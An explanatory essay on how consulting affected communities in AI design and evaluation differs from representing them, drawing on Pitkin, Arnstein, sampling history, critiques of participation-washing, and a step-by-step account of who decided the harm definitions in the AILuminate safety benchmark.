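# Participation and representation in AI design and evaluation: why consulting affected communities may not produce pluralistic definitions of harm

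## What is the difference between taking part and being represented?

Participation in artificial intelligence (AI) means bringing people who do not build a system into decisions about how it works, how it is tested, and whether it should be used at all. These people usually come from an affected community, meaning the people a system affects whether or not they use it. A tenant whose landlord screens applicants with software belongs to one, even if she has never seen the software. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, find two kinds of reasons behind calls for more participation. The first is political, that people have a right to a voice in systems that affect their community. The second concerns knowledge, since the people affected often know things about how a system will work in practice that its designers don't.

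Participation means taking part in a process that shapes a system, a test or a decision, however little influence the participants have. Representation means that one person, group or dataset stands for others who are absent. When a company talks to a dozen people and then reports what "the community" considers harmful, those people have participated, but they may not have represented anyone else. Political theorists and statisticians have both studied this difference, mostly without AI in mind, and their distinctions apply well to AI.

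### What goes into a test for harm

A model evaluation tests what an AI model does. When the test is about harm, somebody usually starts by writing a harm taxonomy, a list of the kinds of harm the test should detect, such as slurs or dangerous medical advice. Somebody then writes or collects prompts for each kind, and the model answers them. Human annotators then label each answer as harmful or safe, though other AI models can also do this by imitating human judgements. A scoring rule turns the labels into a number. If the prompts and the scoring rule stay fixed so that different models can take the same test, the whole package is called a benchmark.

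Each of these steps involves a judgement about harm. If nobody puts a kind of harm on the list, no prompt tests for it, and a model can do that harm and still get a perfect score. If annotators don't recognise an insult that circulates in one town or one religion, they will label it safe. Affected people might take part at several of these steps, and it matters which. Labelling five hundred answers under somebody else's definition of harm and writing that definition both count as participation, but writing it gives people more say over what counts as harm.

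Suppose the staff of a chatbot company pick twelve wheelchair users and pay them to attend an afternoon workshop. The staff ask them which answers about disability they find harmful, take notes, and add three items to the company's taxonomy of harms. All twelve participated, but in what sense, if any, did they represent the wheelchair users who weren't there?

### Four ways to stand for someone

Discussions of representation commonly start with the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book *The Concept of Representation*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*. Pitkin looked at how people use the word and found four views of what representing is. Most of the confusion comes from judging a representative under one view by the standard of another.

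On the formalistic view, representation depends on an institutional arrangement with two parts, authorisation and accountability. Authorisation is how a representative gets the position, for example by election. Accountability is the ability of the represented to punish the representative, or at least to get a response. Neither shows whether the representative is good at the job. The twelve have neither, because no wheelchair user voted for them or can remove them.

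On the descriptive view, a representative resembles the people she stands for or has lived through the same things, and she represents them well if the resemblance is accurate. The twelve do better by this standard, since they all use wheelchairs. But the absent wheelchair users include children and eighty-year-olds, people injured last year and people born with their condition, and somebody has to decide which of these differences the representatives must reflect.

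Symbolic representation depends on what a representative means to the people she represents, and the test is whether they accept her. If wheelchair users elsewhere hear about the workshop and feel that one of their own was there, she represents them symbolically, whatever she said.

On the last view, the substantive one, representation depends on what the representative does. Pitkin defines representing as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". A workshop member who spent the afternoon on her own quarrel with an airline would fail this test, even though she is just like the people she is meant to represent. A lawyer who walks without difficulty, but has spent ten years listening to disabled clients and winning their cases, might pass it. Chasalow and Levy similarly argue that advocates who work with a group but don't belong to it sometimes have the expertise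 needed to protect people's rights.

Pitkin thought that some of these views conflict. For example, descriptive representation left no room for accountability because, as Brown (2006) explains in *Citizen Panels and the Concept of Representation*, people can hardly answer for who they are, only for what they have done. Brown studies citizen panels, in which a group of lay people meet for a few days, question experts and advise on a technical policy. These panels are run more carefully than most corporate workshops, with random selection and balanced expert testimony. But Brown concludes that they lack both parts of formalistic representation, because the public has not authorised the members and cannot hold them to account. As advice, they can offer a range of social perspectives and an informed opinion about the public interest.

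The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on the political theorist Mark Warren, distinguishes citizens who represent only themselves in a public process from those who serve as representatives of other citizens. The members of the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly represented others in this way when they worked on a new electoral system for their province. The two roles can look identical, because the difference lies in whom the organisers and the readers of their report take a participant to be speaking for. Often nobody settles this beforehand. Brown notes that even in direct democracy, the articulate people at a town meeting end up representing the shy ones without anybody having arranged it.

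### A ladder of power

None of Pitkin's four views measures how much power participants have. The standard reference for that is *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969). Sherry Arnstein had advised the US government on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme for rebuilding poor urban neighbourhoods. Her ladder has eight rungs, and a process sits higher the more power citizens have over the end product.

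The two lowest rungs of Arnstein's ladder are manipulation and therapy, which she calls nonparticipation. Officials put residents on rubber-stamp committees or try to cure them of their supposed failings. The next three rungs are tokenism. Informing is one-way communication from officials to residents. In consultation, officials ask for residents' opinions but don't promise to use them. Placation gives a few residents seats on a board, usually too few to win a vote. Residents first gain real power through partnership, where they negotiate and share decisions with officials. They have more under delegated power and the most under citizen control.

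The ladder is persuasive because of its examples. In New Haven, an official told 300 residents that their meeting was "participation in planning" and called for a show of hands on the health clinic and every other part of a plan they had not helped to write. In Philadelphia, residents gained what the ladder calls partnership by threatening to campaign against the city's application for federal money. They won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for their own staff, and a rule that no plan could go to the city council until the city had settled its differences with them.

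Arnstein describes repeated surveys in which poor mothers said they most wanted small playgrounds for their children. Most of the women, she reports, didn't know what else was on offer and asked for something small in the hope of getting something. Had they known that free health insurance was possible, they might have ranked playgrounds lower. Their answers were sincere, but they depended on which options the women knew about. The wheelchair users in the invented workshop are in the same position if the company asks them which answers are harmful but never asks whether the chatbot should give medical advice at all. Their workshop belongs on the consultation rung. Arnstein considers consultation a legitimate step towards something better, but a sham when nothing else accompanies it. AI researchers have since coined the term "participation-washing" for the sham version.

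Fung (2006) argues in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance* that in some settings a consultative role suits the public better than full control. He criticizes Arnstein's ladder for combining a measure of how much influence people have with approval of their having more. He borrows the philosopher John Dewey's image of the man who wears the shoe and knows best where it pinches. If the shoemaker only needs to know where it pinches, the wearer only needs to tell him. Arnstein gives an example in which planners in Denver assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners switched to creating credit institutions. This worked without anyone representing the other residents, because a fact about the shops is true even if only one resident mentions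 it.

One person can report some facts about harm, such as that a certain word is an insult in their town. But the people affected by a joke about disability may disagree about whether it is harmful enough to block, and then it matters a good deal whose complaints reach the system's designers.

Arnstein's ladder does not address who takes part. A 1968 government study that Arnstein summarises found that the residents active in most Model Cities programmes came largely from the upwardly mobile working class. Their agreement with a city's plans was unlikely to reflect the views of the unemployed, the young, the more militant or the poorest. Giving these residents a majority on the board would have moved the programme up several rungs without making them more representative. Arnstein conceded that the ladder treats the powerless as one bloc, although they disagree among themselves. Fung's framework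 treats who takes part and how much authority they have as separate dimensions, so a process can score high on one and low on the other. Most public meetings are open to everybody, but the people who attend are on average richer, better educated and more opinionated than the public at large.

### Four meanings of "representative"

Telling the company to find a representative group is an incomplete answer, because "representative" has at least four meanings. Chasalow and Levy show that people have shifted between these meanings for more than a century.

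Sometimes "representative" means typical, and what counts as typical tends to depend on someone's idea of what is normal. In 1929 the sociologists Helen and Robert Lynd published *Middletown*, a study of Muncie, Indiana, which they had chosen to be "as representative as possible" of American life. They had also looked for a city with few Black or foreign-born residents, and admitted that this made it unusual for an industrial city. One of their tables shows schoolchildren's answers to whether the white race is the best on earth, but leaves out the Black children's answers. Newspapers received the book as a portrait of America.

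The word can also mean proportionate, so that a small group has the same mix of people as the whole. The statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer aimed for this when he argued for sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895. A third meaning is coverage, where every relevant group is present in useful numbers whatever its size. The AI bias researchers Buolamwini and Raji used this meaning when they coined "user-representative" for datasets with equal numbers from each subgroup of users. Quite often the word means little more than inclusive, with a good variety of people.

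Suppose a community of 10,000 people includes 1,000 members of a religious minority, and that 80% of the minority and 20% of everyone else consider a certain chatbot joke harmful. In a proportionate sample of 100 people, ten would come from the minority and, on average, 26% of the sample would call the joke harmful. In a covering sample with fifty people from each group, the average would be 50%. Both samples are valid, but the even split gives a much more precise estimate of what the minority thinks. A statistician can still recover the community-wide figure of 26% by counting each minority member of the sample as 20 people (1,000 divided by 50) and each of the others as 180. The statistician Jerzy Neyman set out the theory behind this in 1934. He applied the word "representative" to the method of sampling, and on his account an uneven sample is acceptable as long as everyone's chance of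 selection is known.

Weighting works for surveys but not for a panel of twelve people who have to talk to one another. If the organisers draw twelve people at random from this community, there is a 28% chance (0.9¹²) that none of them belongs to the minority. Brown therefore prefers a cross-section for small panels, with at least one person from each group that matters to the topic, and accepts that such a panel can't be used to estimate how many people outside it hold each view. Anyone who wants a benchmark's test items to be representative faces the same choice between a random sample and a cross-section. Arithmetic can't determine whether 26% is enough to call the joke harmful, or whether the minority's 80% should settle it.

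### The crop reporters

Representation and participation can also trade off against each other, as an example in Chasalow and Levy illustrates. In 1862, speculators were spreading false information about harvests at farmers' expense. The *American Agriculturist*, a farming magazine, asked its readers in every town to consult together and pick one man of good judgement to estimate how the main local crops were doing. A few hundred such reports would give a fair approximation of the national average. The new US Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method and built a lasting network of volunteer crop reporters.

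Their neighbours valued these men for being unusually discerning, and nobody meant them to resemble other farmers. In Pitkin's terms, they had a rough sort of authorisation and very little likeness. By the 1920s the figures were becoming inaccurate, partly because the neighbours were misleading the reporters. The department then asked farmers to report on their own farms only. This turned each farmer from a spokesman into an example, and the old reporters made poor examples because of the unusual discernment that had qualified them as spokesmen.

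The eventual remedy was probability sampling, in which statisticians choose farms at random, with known probabilities. Farmers could refuse to answer, and some did, but they couldn't volunteer. The long relationships with local reporters ended. Under the New Deal, the government also came to want the figures mainly for planning its own interventions, and less for farmers to use. Chasalow and Levy quote a historical study's conclusion that "representativity had replaced participation". Brown similarly observes that choosing citizens by lot gives everyone an equal chance of being invited but doesn't let anyone volunteer.

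The old network had excluded nearly every farmer in the country from reporting, and its numbers had become unreliable. The sample was probably better for farmers who wanted an accurate picture of the harvest, but those who wanted to help produce that picture were worse off.

### Present in the data, absent from the decision

Put the two ideas together and four situations are possible. The examples in the table are simplified.

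| | Someone or something stands for the absent members | Nothing stands for the absent members |
|---|---|---|
| **Members of the group take part** | Tenants elect delegates, who vote on whether their city may use software that ranks housing applicants | A chatbot company asks twelve wheelchair users, picked by its staff, what they find harmful, and they speak for themselves |
| **No member takes part** | Predictive-policing software learns from arrest records in which one neighbourhood appears again and again | Engineers write a harm taxonomy without consulting, or collecting any data from, speakers of a small language who will use the model |

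Where the workshop belongs in the table depends on which view of representation is used. The twelve participants resemble the absent wheelchair users in one respect, so on the descriptive view they belong one column to the left, while on the formalistic view they stay where they are. In practice, people tend to make this move without acknowledging it, when they treat the company's notes on what twelve people said as a finding about what wheelchair users think.

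Predictive policing software uses police records to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. If officers patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than others, they will record more offences there, even if crime is no more common there. Its residents will then be over-represented in the data, but they may have had no say in whether the police bought the software, what it predicts or how officers use the predictions.

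People can be overrepresented in data and still have no one representing them, because "represent" has two meanings. Fossen distinguishes them in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*. Representing people can mean acting for them, which is a relation between two parties. It can also mean portraying them as something, which adds a third term, as when records portray residents *as likely offenders*. Collecting more data about people does not give them someone who acts for them. Chasalow and Levy warn that the pursuit of representative data can itself lead to surveillance, especially of those least able to resist it, and they mention a 2019 workshop titled "Please Don't Include Us".

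When a company announces that it has consulted a community about harm, it may still be unclear whether it gave a say to only a few people, those with the time or connections to take part, and whether those people can represent the rest in any of Pitkin's senses. The answer to the first question doesn't settle the second. An elected council also gives a say to only a few people, but its voters can remove them. A company might recruit far more widely, among people who disagree so much about harm that none of them could speak for the others.

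## Why did AI researchers turn to affected communities, and what did critics object to?

AI researchers took the idea of designing systems with the people affected from older fields, where supporters and critics had argued about it for decades. Accounts usually begin in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when workers helped design the technology they would use in their jobs (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020, *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*). According to *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022), the aim was workplace democracy. Researchers and workers shared what they knew about new machines, which helped unions bargain over how employers introduced them.

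*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) gives the example of UTOPIA, a project that developed computer tools with newspaper workers and produced a legal agreement backed by trade union authority, so managers couldn't simply ignore workers' ideas they disliked. Large American companies, by contrast, took up participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s to get better office products faster and at lower cost. Birhane and colleagues note that customers sometimes got a better product, but that the people who helped design it were very unlikely to gain any power.

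### Participation in development aid

Aid agencies took up participation a little later. A book review in Alliance magazine traces participatory development to the 1980s and the influence of Robert Chambers, a development researcher at Sussex University. Chambers and others were reacting to schemes that distant experts had planned and that had worked badly. The reviewer sums up their outlook as "ordinary people know best".

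*Participation: The New Tyranny?* (Cooke and Kothari, 2001) is a collection of essays by social scientists and development specialists, many of whom had worked on participatory development projects themselves. They argued that participation could lead to an unjust and illegitimate use of power. In their opening chapter, Cooke and Kothari describe several ways this happens. Funders and agencies keep control of the decisions despite the talk of participation. Group meetings can also give more power to people who are already powerful locally. If an agency asks a village meeting to choose between a well and a road, the landowners may do most of the talking, and the agency then records their choice as the village's. Once participation becomes compulsory, it can also crowd out other methods that would have worked better.

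Birhane and colleagues find the same pattern in Britain's African colonies in the 1920s, where officials ruled through local chiefs and said the chiefs' involvement made their rule legitimate. They also quote a French poster from May 1968 that conjugates "to participate" for "I", "you", "he" and "we", but ends with "they profit".

Three years after *The New Tyranny?*, Hickey and Mohan (2004) complained in *Participation, from tyranny to transformation?* that it had become fashionable to dismiss participation as more rhetoric than substance, and they collected newer approaches in its defence. AI researchers who later became interested could therefore have read about both the enthusiasm for participation and the disillusionment with it, but Birhane and colleagues say that AI research often lacks this history.

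### The 2020 workshop

In July 2020 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, hosted a workshop on participation. In *Participatory Approaches to Machine Learning*, its organisers, Kulynych, Madras and colleagues (2020), noted that the designers of a machine-learning system typically have far more power over it than the people affected by its decisions, who often can't contest those decisions. ICML's abstract for the workshop also criticises researchers already working on fairness because they often looked for centralised solutions, which gave designers still more power. For example, an engineer who adjusts a model to treat two groups equally also decides what equal treatment means.

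Hanna, Amironesei and colleagues (2020) applied this to evaluation in their workshop paper, *Bringing the People Back In*. They observed that researchers had paid much attention to biased content in datasets but comparatively little to the values behind them. They proposed to study how and why people had built benchmark datasets, and whose values had influenced the choice of data. The workshop also included speakers who weren't researchers, such as Tawana Petty, who was campaigning against police use of facial recognition in Detroit and spoke on ICML's *Panel 1* (2020).

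### The case for participation

Supporters give several reasons for participation, and these don't all require the same thing. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) call the right to a voice a normative motivation, because on this view including people is right whether or not it improves the product. *Participatory AI* (2025) argues that who benefits from AI and who bears its burdens are political questions, which company boards and technical teams now settle without democratic input.

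The best example of the argument from knowledge in Birhane and colleagues' paper is Masakhane, an online community of more than 400 people from over 20 countries who work on translation software for African languages. Anyone could join, and members voted on meeting agendas, collected and annotated the language data, and judged the translations. They produced 46 benchmarks, covering translation from English into 39 African languages and from three languages into English. Engineers who didn't speak the languages could hardly have made these benchmarks without the members' help.

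A third argument, and the one companies accept most easily, is that participation produces better systems. In *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), a practitioner at a large AI company calls it good business, because if people help you build something that meets their needs, you will make more money. The final argument is that participation provides legitimacy. *From inclusion to illusion* (Corsi, Melis and colleagues, 2025) describes how Western democracies added citizen juries and public debates to their ordinary institutions from the 1990s onwards, hoping that open discussion would make policies better and more acceptable. Supporters of participatory AI hope for the same benefits.

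Participation can also give people the means to refuse. Over ten days in 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language, enough to build speech recognition and spell-checkers. They then kept the recordings from companies, arguing that sharing them would let outsiders with no connection to the language shape its future. Birhane and colleagues reasonably present this as participation working well, but the Māori speakers held the data, while most people consulted about a chatbot hold nothing that its developer needs.

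### Participation-washing

Sloane and colleagues were responding to the workshop's call for more democratic machine learning. They thought the aim was honourable but warned of "participation-washing", or sham participation. They distinguished participation as work, as consultation and as justice.

Participation as work is the least familiar of these. ImageNet, a dataset of millions of pictures that became a foundation of modern image recognition, used photographs taken by hundreds of thousands of people and labelled by paid online workers. Anyone who picks out the traffic lights to prove they are human may also be labelling data. On this account, machine learning is already intensely participatory, but people do much of the work without consent, credit or pay.

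In participation as consultation, designers run short projects, such as a workshop or a hackathon, and then leave. Sloane and colleagues draw their warnings from architecture and city planning. When cities began to require participation workshops before granting permits, some workshops became performances, and the experts ignored what people had asked for. Participation as justice means a long partnership in which designers and communities work together and both benefit. Sloane and colleagues doubt that a company can do this, and call design justice in a corporate setting almost an oxymoron.

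Sloane and colleagues' most useful argument is about scale. A software company makes money by selling the same product in new places at little extra cost. Suppose it consults nurses in one hospital while designing a tool, then sells the tool to 500 hospitals. Repeating the consultation at the other 499 would cost too much for this business model to work, so the company usually won't, and what it learned from the first nurses becomes less relevant with each sale. They therefore ask for consultation designed for each context, with a continuing budget. They also want consent, a way to opt out and payment for people whose labour improves a system, along with a public database of failed participation projects.

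Later writers have used "participation-washing" for at least two complaints. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) applies it to a show of inclusion that hides low-paid or unpaid annotation work. In *RelAItionship Building* (2025), it means manufacturing consent for undemocratic decisions. Paying annotators properly would address only the first complaint.

Birhane and colleagues share many of these worries, although six of the seven worked at Google or DeepMind. They still want participation to grow, but they argue that activities run by private companies can't replace democratic politics, where citizens hold rights and decision-makers answer to them. Some matters, such as the coercive enforcement of law, need stronger legitimacy than any workshop can provide. They also warn that companies can take over what communities make. Masakhane's members worked in the open, so a company with more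 computing power could use their data to build a product that does little for the languages' speakers.

Critics objected that participation can improve a system without giving anybody a say over its purpose. One of their examples is the Data Cards Playbook, a set of activities and templates that helps groups document a dataset. Participants get clear tasks, and the documentation may well improve, but they have little or no room to ask what the dataset is for. Better documentation could improve a vision system that somebody then uses to target refugees.

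Defenders of participation can fairly reply that some of its benefits are hard to see. Birhane and colleagues mention confidence, skills and social ties, which build up slowly and which cost-benefit analyses tend to miss.

### What participants decided in eighty projects

Sloane and colleagues argued from examples, so they left open how common the problem was. To find out, Delgado and colleagues searched the ACM Digital Library, a large collection of computing research, and the main AI conferences for papers that described using participatory methods to design an AI system. They ended up with 80 papers from fields such as healthcare, education and content moderation. Two team members coded each paper with a framework drawn from nine traditions of participation, and the team interviewed 12 researchers who had written some of the papers.

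The framework has four questions about a project: why participation is needed, what is on the table, who is involved, and what form participation takes. For each question, a project can fall into one of four modes. When a team *consults* people, it might ask them to rank a list of options. When it *includes* them, they might discuss options it has already chosen. When it *collaborates* with them, they help create the options. When people *own* a project, they also help decide how the process runs and what comes out of it. Delgado and colleagues want researchers to say how much power they are offering, but don't claim that every project should aim for ownership.

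| In how many of the 80 projects did participants... | Projects |
|---|---|
| help shape the user interface? | 80 |
| give their preferences or values, for example in surveys, interviews or role-play? | 68 |
| meet the researchers more than once? | 18 |
| take part in order to shape the system's scope and purpose? | 8 |
| have input on the model itself, such as its features or decision thresholds? | 8 |
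| stay involved throughout the project? | 3 |
| have the option of ruling out AI? | 0 |

The zero at the bottom is weaker evidence than it looks, because Delgado and colleagues only included papers that described the design of an AI system. A team that residents had persuaded to drop AI and hire more social workers would probably not have written a paper that fitted the search. The figure of 8 for scope and purpose is stronger evidence, since the selection criteria didn't exclude such projects. (It is sometimes given as ten projects, as in Gautam (2024), *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism*, but it is 10% of 80.) However, the review missed work outside computing conferences, including reports by policy institutes, and community groups that don't write academic papers may give people more control.

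The interviews help explain the numbers, since researchers described grant deadlines, company targets and laws that stopped them from involving certain people, such as children. Many had wanted to do more. One admitted, "When I say participatory, I mean two hours," but argued that two hours was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues argue that this is not always true, because a token exercise can use up people's time, strengthen whoever is already powerful in a community, or replace a more serious process that might otherwise have happened.

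### Inside the companies

Most of those interviewees came from universities, while companies build the most widely used models. Groves and colleagues at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, interviewed nine practitioners from commercial AI labs and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. They found that practitioners had good intentions but made little use of participatory methods. When asked which methods they had used, people tended to list methods they had heard of. They most often mentioned consulting people outside the company, who were generally experts, with few members of the public.

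None of the participation that the interviewed practitioners described gave participants power to make decisions. One practitioner at a large company remembered being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants, and also described how a company can reassure itself: "Oh, yeah, we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine." Both remarks come from one interviewee, so they show only that this happens somewhere. Interviewees more widely described obstacles to participation: it cost money, nobody was clearly responsible for it, and companies saw a commercial risk in publishing what they had done.

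General-purpose models made consultation even harder. People who worked on a specific product found it easier to ask useful questions, because participants could picture the product. One interviewee had brought members of the public together to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models at a high level, but the discussion lacked focus and the company saw no useful result. A chatbot company that asks people what "harm" means in general is likely to have the same trouble.

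The study is small and almost four years old, and Groves and colleagues admit that labs may have done participatory work that their staff didn't know about or couldn't discuss. But most of the people they recruited were already interested in participation, so if these people knew of little such work, there probably wasn't much.

### What later work adds

*Participatory AI Justice in HCI* (Lupetti, Zaga and Cila, 2026) reviews 26 articles, selected from 202, on connections between participatory AI, design and justice. In ten of these, researchers and participants mainly exchanged information to guide a design. Five attempted or recommended a more equal partnership. Participants seldom came from community-run organisations. Lupetti and colleagues consider this a serious gap because such organisations can contest or refuse a project in a way that scattered individuals can't.

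Eighteen of the 26 articles that Lupetti and colleagues selected concern the earliest stage, when people define the problem. On this point, their results look more hopeful than those of Delgado and colleagues. The difference does not show progress since 2023, because Lupetti and colleagues chose articles about justice, and people who write about justice are more likely to care about early involvement. Several of the 26 are also theoretical essays, including the one by Sloane and colleagues.

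Some of the same researchers organised a conference panel on the limits of participatory AI. In their paper for the panel, *Participatory AI & Social Justice*, Lupetti, Harrington and colleagues (2026) say that participation still tends to be short-term and consultative. They question whether labelling data should count as participation at all, because labellers lack power and agency. They also take up the idea of a "participatory ceiling", which extends the older argument about scale. Foundation models are large models that many other products depend on, and their makers want them to work nearly everywhere, so no single community can do much to shape them.

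A common explanation for why participation keeps going wrong after decades of criticism is that it lacks legal force. *The urban right to AI* (2026), for instance, contrasts surveys and one-off consultations with enforceable rights, and argues for powers to audit a system or trigger a pause. Pandey and Saxena think legal force is necessary but not enough. They describe a "legibility trap", drawing on James Scott's work on how states simplify social life so that officials can administer it. An agency that wants credit for consulting people has to document it, and it documents what fits on a form, such as attendance figures and summarised feedback. A request for clearer wording fits, but "Don't build this" tends to disappear because it doesn't.

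Pandey and Saxena tested the idea on 22 documents from three American cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials use software to score families when somebody reports possible child abuse or neglect. The county's FAQ mentions six project meetings with the community. Pandey and Saxena checked the county's own evaluation to see who had taken part, and found caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. No document showed that the families whose data went into the software had taken part. In separate research, affected families objected that the tool treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting, but this objection doesn't appear in the official documents.

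The Detroit police acquired facial recognition in 2017 without public input. In September 2020, two months after the ICML panel, Petty told the city council that Detroit was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council renewed the contract. A later ordinance required a public hearing and a council vote before the police could use new surveillance technology, but it made an exception for emergencies and let the police define what counted as one.

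Oakland, California, went further by requiring its council to consider the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission before approving surveillance technology, and to find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena count this as a partial escape from the trap, which they credit to years of political organising outside the city government. But the commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and plaintiffs in a lawsuit contended that the police and the city attorney had failed to hand over documents the commission had requested.

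This explanation is plausible, and the Allegheny case supports it well, but it is an interpretation of documents from three cases that Pandey and Saxena chose because they differed. Documents can show that officials left something out of the record, but not whether they considered it before deciding. The main source for the Detroit vote is a local radio station's report, which may also have left things out.

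The explanation poses a problem for one popular remedy. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a "participation ledger" that would record whom a project recruited and whether their contributions changed anything. The ledger would make some kinds of participation-washing harder, but the paper concedes that organisations might concentrate on filling in the fields without redistributing power, so it also calls for independent oversight.

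### Two different objections

Critics of participatory AI often combine two objections, that participants lack power and that they don't represent people who are absent. Corsi and colleagues, drawing on public policy research, state them separately: participants often have little or no influence on decisions, and it is uncertain how well they reflect the range of interests in society, particularly as they are less accountable than elected politicians.

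The figures from Delgado and colleagues support both objections. Only 8 of the 80 projects involved people in order to shape scope and purpose, so few offered participants power over those decisions. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80, which is a reason to doubt that the participants represented anyone else. One researcher admitted starting with whoever was easiest to contact and leaving out the people the project was meant to benefit. Even an open invitation leaves people out. "It is never everyone," Birhane and colleagues write, and those left out are typically the worst-off, people who struggle to read and people without free time.

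Power has received more attention than representation. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) observes that work on participatory AI often focuses more on how people take part than on who they are. Some writers treat the two problems as one. Bondre, in an essay for an AI ethics institute in Munich, notes that projects often fill up with educated, tech-savvy people while claiming to represent the community, but concludes that the real test is whether communities can change or stop a technology. That test would show how much power a community has, but not which of its members get to use it.

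In Detroit, Councilmember James Tate defended the police's technology by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena think this reduced Petty's criticism of racist surveillance to one more preference that could be outweighed. But Tate was also speaking for affected people, some of them presumably Black residents. Both had support, Petty from a coalition of civil rights groups and Tate from his voters. Giving affected residents the final decision would have taken power from the council, but somebody would still have had to find out what those residents wanted.

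Fixing one problem can make the other worse. Suppose the invented chatbot company now gives its twelve workshop participants, all wheelchair users, a veto over its list of harms. They have real power, so the first objection is much weaker. But twelve people chosen by the company's staff can now overrule every other wheelchair user, so it matters much more whether they are typical. If the company instead surveyed 2,000 randomly chosen wheelchair users, it would get a far better picture of what they think, but unless it promised to act on the results, it could still ignore them.

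The objections weaken some arguments for participation more than others. They weaken the argument from knowledge least, as Arnstein's example of the Denver shops showed. Lack of power does the most damage to the argument that people have a right to a voice, because that right means little if nobody has to listen. The argument from legitimacy is open to both objections, because people who weren't in the room can ask what the participants decided and why those participants were there.

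Masakhane's members had unusual control over their project, and they were unelected volunteers. This may not matter much for translation, since fluent speakers will usually agree that a sentence is wrong, though they may well disagree about whether it is harmful.

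## Who decides what counts as harm in AI evaluations today?

A definition of harm usually starts as a document, such as a company's policy on what its models must refuse or an outside organisation's list of hazards. By the time the document has led to prompts, labels and a score, several groups have each decided part of what the score means.

AILuminate illustrates these steps well because its makers have described nearly all of them. It comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of companies and universities known for measuring how fast computers run AI. The benchmark sends a chatbot requests for dangerous, illegal or otherwise unwanted content in twelve categories and counts how many of its answers break the rules (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). The results may soon affect people who have never heard of the test, because MLCommons (2026) has announced a programme, backed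 by Google, Microsoft, Qualcomm and the accounting firm KPMG, to turn the scores into a risk label for organisations deciding which AI to buy.

| Step | Result in AILuminate | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard list | Twelve categories, such as hate, privacy and violent crimes | A few researchers wrote most of the first draft, and a working group agreed the final list |
| Test prompts | 24,000 prompts in English | Three suppliers that MLCommons paid |
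| Labelling guide | Rules for telling acceptable answers from unacceptable ones | The working group |
| Labels | One verdict on each answer | Annotators from two contractors, whose labels helped to train the AI models that now do the job |
| Grade | Five grades from Poor to Excellent | The working group, using other models' scores as the yardstick |

### Who wrote the hazard list

According to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), a small number of the paper's authors did most of the work of drafting the list over ten weeks, with suggestions from the working group's weekly meetings. They interviewed 12 civil society experts from outside the group. They also read more than 25 existing taxonomies and more than ten sets of guidelines from industry moderation teams, so company policies influenced the list, although no single company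 wrote it.

The paper thanks people from the Antisemitism Policy Trust, the Human Trafficking Foundation and Thorn, which works against child sexual abuse. In Pitkin's terms, such people may represent victims substantively, by knowing and pursuing their interests. But the account of the drafting doesn't mention victims choosing these people or speaking for themselves.

The draft had thirteen categories. AILuminate has twelve, because elections moved into a category called "specialised advice". The working group settled such questions by consensus. Anybody could join, and according to MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability*, volunteers needed no previous experience or education. Someone who attended every week therefore had more say than most people companies consult about harm.

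Few people outside the field are likely to have taken part in the group. In January 2025 it met on Fridays at 8.30 a.m. Pacific time, which is 10 p.m. in Delhi and half past midnight in Singapore. Ghosh and colleagues say that its members were mainly researchers and engineers. The three chairs came from Google, Stanford and the Eindhoven University of Technology. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) also listed civil society representatives and experts from Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, which make the kind of model the benchmark tests.

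### From the list to a grade

The category definitions reflect decisions that affected people might well dispute. In the hate category, an answer fails if it demeans people for sensitive personal characteristics, but not if it demeans them for their profession, politics or criminal record. A man who still can't rent a flat twenty years after leaving prison might want criminal records included. The 2024 draft gave prostitution as an example of a sex-related crime and the 2025 version doesn't, a change that many sex workers would welcome and some campaigners against prostitution would not. Version 1.0 has no category for social bias, though a separate group was working on a test for it, starting with stereotypes about men and women in English-speaking parts of American life.

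MLCommons chose its prompt suppliers from more than 25 candidates. Six of its members scored a shortlist on organisation, proposal quality, earlier work and expertise, method, and cost, with no separate criterion for ties to affected people.

Annotators then labelled a sample of chatbot answers, three annotators to each answer, and the majority decided. Under the guide, they had to follow the policy "regardless of personal views and beliefs". This makes the labels more consistent, but an annotator who recognises an insult to her own community must pass the answer if the policy doesn't cover it. MLCommons used the labels to train AI models to judge answers. A confidential combination of models now labels the answers, and people check only a small share.

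Some of the rules are easy to apply but only loosely connected to harm. Annotators judge medical, legal, financial and electoral advice by whether it carries a disclaimer, and ignore whether it is true. A chatbot can give the wrong dose of a medicine and still pass if it tells the user to consult a doctor, but it fails if it gives the correct opening hours of a polling station without a disclaimer or a link to an official source.

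AILuminate's raw score is the percentage of answers that break the rules. The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each category, so a score of 1% means 120 such answers. The overall score is the same whether all 120 infringe copyright or all 120 sexualise children. AILuminate also grades each category separately, which would reveal the difference, but the overall grade gives all twelve categories equal weight.

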